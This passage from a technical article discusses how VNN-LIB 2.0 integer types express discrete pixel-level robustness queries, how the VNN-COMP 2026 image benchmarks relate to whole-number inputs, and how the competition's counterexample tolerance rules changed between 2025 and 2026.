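VNN-LIB 2.0 takes its other types from ONNX. Roy and colleagues name `int32` as an example, and NVIDIA's list of ONNX data types also includes an unsigned 8-bit integer, whose range is exactly 0 to 255. With integer inputs, the query can use grey levels directly:

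```
(declare-network classifier
  (declare-input X int32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] 99))
(assert (<= X[0] 101))
(assert (>= X[1] 199))
(assert (<= X[1] 201))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

Only the nine stored images within the budget satisfy these bounds. A counterexample must have the declared type, so a verifier cannot return 99.5. The bounds are also exact, because they are integers and need no rounding.

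The network file must also change, because its input type must match the declaration and the language does not convert between types. An ordinary file with float32 inputs therefore cannot be used with this query. The user has to add the normalisation to the front of the network, starting with a conversion from integers to float32. The file then describes the whole classifier, f = g ∘ T in Bu and colleagues' notation, instead of only the network g.

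A proof for this query would establish the discrete guarantee for the network as executed, including its rounding errors. Most current verifiers cannot prove this because they assume exact arithmetic. An easier query, with integer pixels and an exact real-valued network, is not allowed because a query that uses `real` must use it for every input and output.

Users can get around this by listing the allowed values. If the network reads grey levels, a `real` query can contain this line for the first pixel:

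```
(assert (or (== X[0] 99) (== X[0] 100) (== X[0] 101)))
```

Listing three allowed values for each of the 3,072 inputs in a CIFAR-10 image takes only 9,216 equalities. But some software converts these alternatives into a list of separate cases, and the official parser, *VNN-LIB Python*, offers this conversion. The list would have 3³⁰⁷² entries, one for each allowed 8-bit image.

Another option is to put a rounding step at the front of the network, as in Jia and Rinard's binarised networks. If the bounds are whole grey levels, an ordinary real-valued query about the modified network is then equivalent to a query about the original network restricted to integer pixel values.

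| Query | Inputs covered | Network arithmetic | What a proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | Real numbers | Unspecified, usually exact | Usually the continuous guarantee |
| 2.0 with `real` | Real numbers | Exact | The continuous guarantee |
| 2.0 with `float32` | Float32 numbers | As executed | Safety for every float32 array within the bounds |
| 2.0 with `int32` inputs and normalisation in the network | Whole grey levels | As executed | The discrete guarantee, including rounding errors |
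| 2.0 with `real` and listed values, or a rounding step | Effectively whole grey levels | Exact | The discrete guarantee |

None of the 13 tool descriptions in VNN-COMP 2026 mentions proofs restricted to integer inputs. SobolBox has a search mode for inputs that are 0 or 1, but that mode can only find counterexamples. PyRAT may be able to handle the rounding step, which amounts to adding 0.5 and rounding down, because its developers list the floor function as supported. It may still not prove much this way, because rounding leaves an interval such as 99 to 101 unchanged until the verifier splits it.

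Checking which features a verifier supports may become easier, because the standard includes a command for reporting a verifier's capabilities and the *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects the results. Developers can therefore adopt the new format without supporting every feature.

### The image benchmarks of 2026

No image benchmark described in the VNN-COMP 2026 report requires whole-number inputs. All 24 benchmarks in the regular track are also available in the VNN-LIB 1.0 format, which has no integer type, so none of them can depend on one.

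One of them tests vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Each channel of a pixel can take at most three stored values within that budget, but the query covers every real number between the lowest and highest of them.

The choice of test images also makes this benchmark poorly suited to revealing differences between the two guarantees. Its designers ran projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts and removed every image for which it found an adversarial example. According to Ladner and colleagues, they also removed images that a simple proof method could verify. The guarantees differ on an image that has a fractional counterexample but no 8-bit one, and the attack may have removed such images.

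The traffic-sign benchmark has 45 queries, from three networks, three images per network and budgets of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. The budgets are presumably in grey levels, since a budget of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale would allow every possible image. Whole-number inputs would suit the benchmark well, because the networks are binarised and one has only −1 and 1 as parameters. That network's first-layer sums would then be whole numbers small enough for float32 to store exactly. With fractional pixels, a rounding error could flip the sign of a sum close to zero, and these networks pass on only the sign.

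Other benchmarks have no natural grid of grey levels:

- MetaRoom computes a range for each pixel from tiny camera movements, some as small as 0.00001 metres. Such a range might contain only one whole grey level, or none.
- The distribution-shift benchmark joins an image generator to an MNIST classifier. The query constrains the generator's settings, and the generated picture goes straight to the classifier without becoming a file.

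Requiring whole-number pixels everywhere would therefore be a mistake. In the distribution-shift benchmark, fractional values are what the classifier actually receives.

Of the benchmarks described, only SAT ReLU forces its inputs to be whole numbers (0 or 1), using the extra network output mentioned earlier.

### Which counterexamples the competition accepts

When one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. Before 2026, they allowed small violations of the query's constraints to make up for floating-point errors. Ladner and colleagues explain that two contradictory answers could therefore both be correct.

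Suppose a network has one input x, the query requires x ≤ 0.5, and the margin is 0.5000005 − x. The margin is positive for every allowed input, so a proof of robustness is correct. But if the organisers tolerate violations of the bound by up to 0.000001, another tool can submit x = 0.5000008 as a counterexample, since the margin is negative there, even though the original query excludes that input.

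Small tolerances affected many results in 2025. The organisers found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, therefore scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. In the regular track, these tools had different numbers of incorrect results:

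| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

Each tool lost as many accepted proofs as it gained incorrect results, evidently because the looser check accepted counterexamples that contradicted those proofs. Some of the proofs may still have been correct for the original query, but SobolBox's method is unsound, so many of its claims could have been false.

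The 2026 rule treats inputs and outputs differently. The organisers run each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX networks, and classify it as follows:

| Submitted input | Outputs in the reference run | Points | Can overturn another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly within the query's bounds | Satisfy the query exactly | 10 | Yes |
| Exactly within the query's bounds | Miss by at most 0.0001 | 10 | No |
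| Exactly within the query's bounds | Miss by more than 0.0001 | −150 | No |
| Outside the bounds by any amount | Any | −150 | No |

The input x = 0.5000008 from the example would now fail. Exact input checks also make the rounding of decimals in a query more important. If a file gives the upper bound for grey level 101 as 0.396078, a stored image with that pixel at level 101 is an invalid counterexample, because 101/255 is slightly larger than 0.396078.

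The output tolerance can still allow unintended inputs. In SAT ReLU, the condition that inputs are 0 or 1 is an output constraint, so a tool could get full points for an input very slightly away from 0 or 1.

Two contradictory answers can also both earn points. If one tool proves robustness and another finds an input whose outputs miss by 0.00005, each receives 10 points, and the rule does not determine which is right. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run uses finite-precision arithmetic, so it can disagree with a correct proof about real numbers, as in the floating-point counterexamples described earlier. The hardware also varies, because the reference run uses the processor each team chose for its tool.

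An output tolerance may not help much with the traffic-sign networks. When an intermediate value changes sign, later values can change by far more than 0.0001, so a tool and the reference run could give completely different results for an input near the point where the sign changes.

The 2026 rule does not require a counterexample to be a stored image. For the one-pixel network that fails only between grey levels 0 and 1, a verifier that checks stored images would correctly find no 8-bit counterexample and report robustness. If another tool submitted t = 0.5, the competition would accept it and deduct 150 points from the first tool, the value of 15 correct answers. Developers who want to enter a verifier for stored images therefore need benchmarks whose queries restrict the inputs to whole grey levels.
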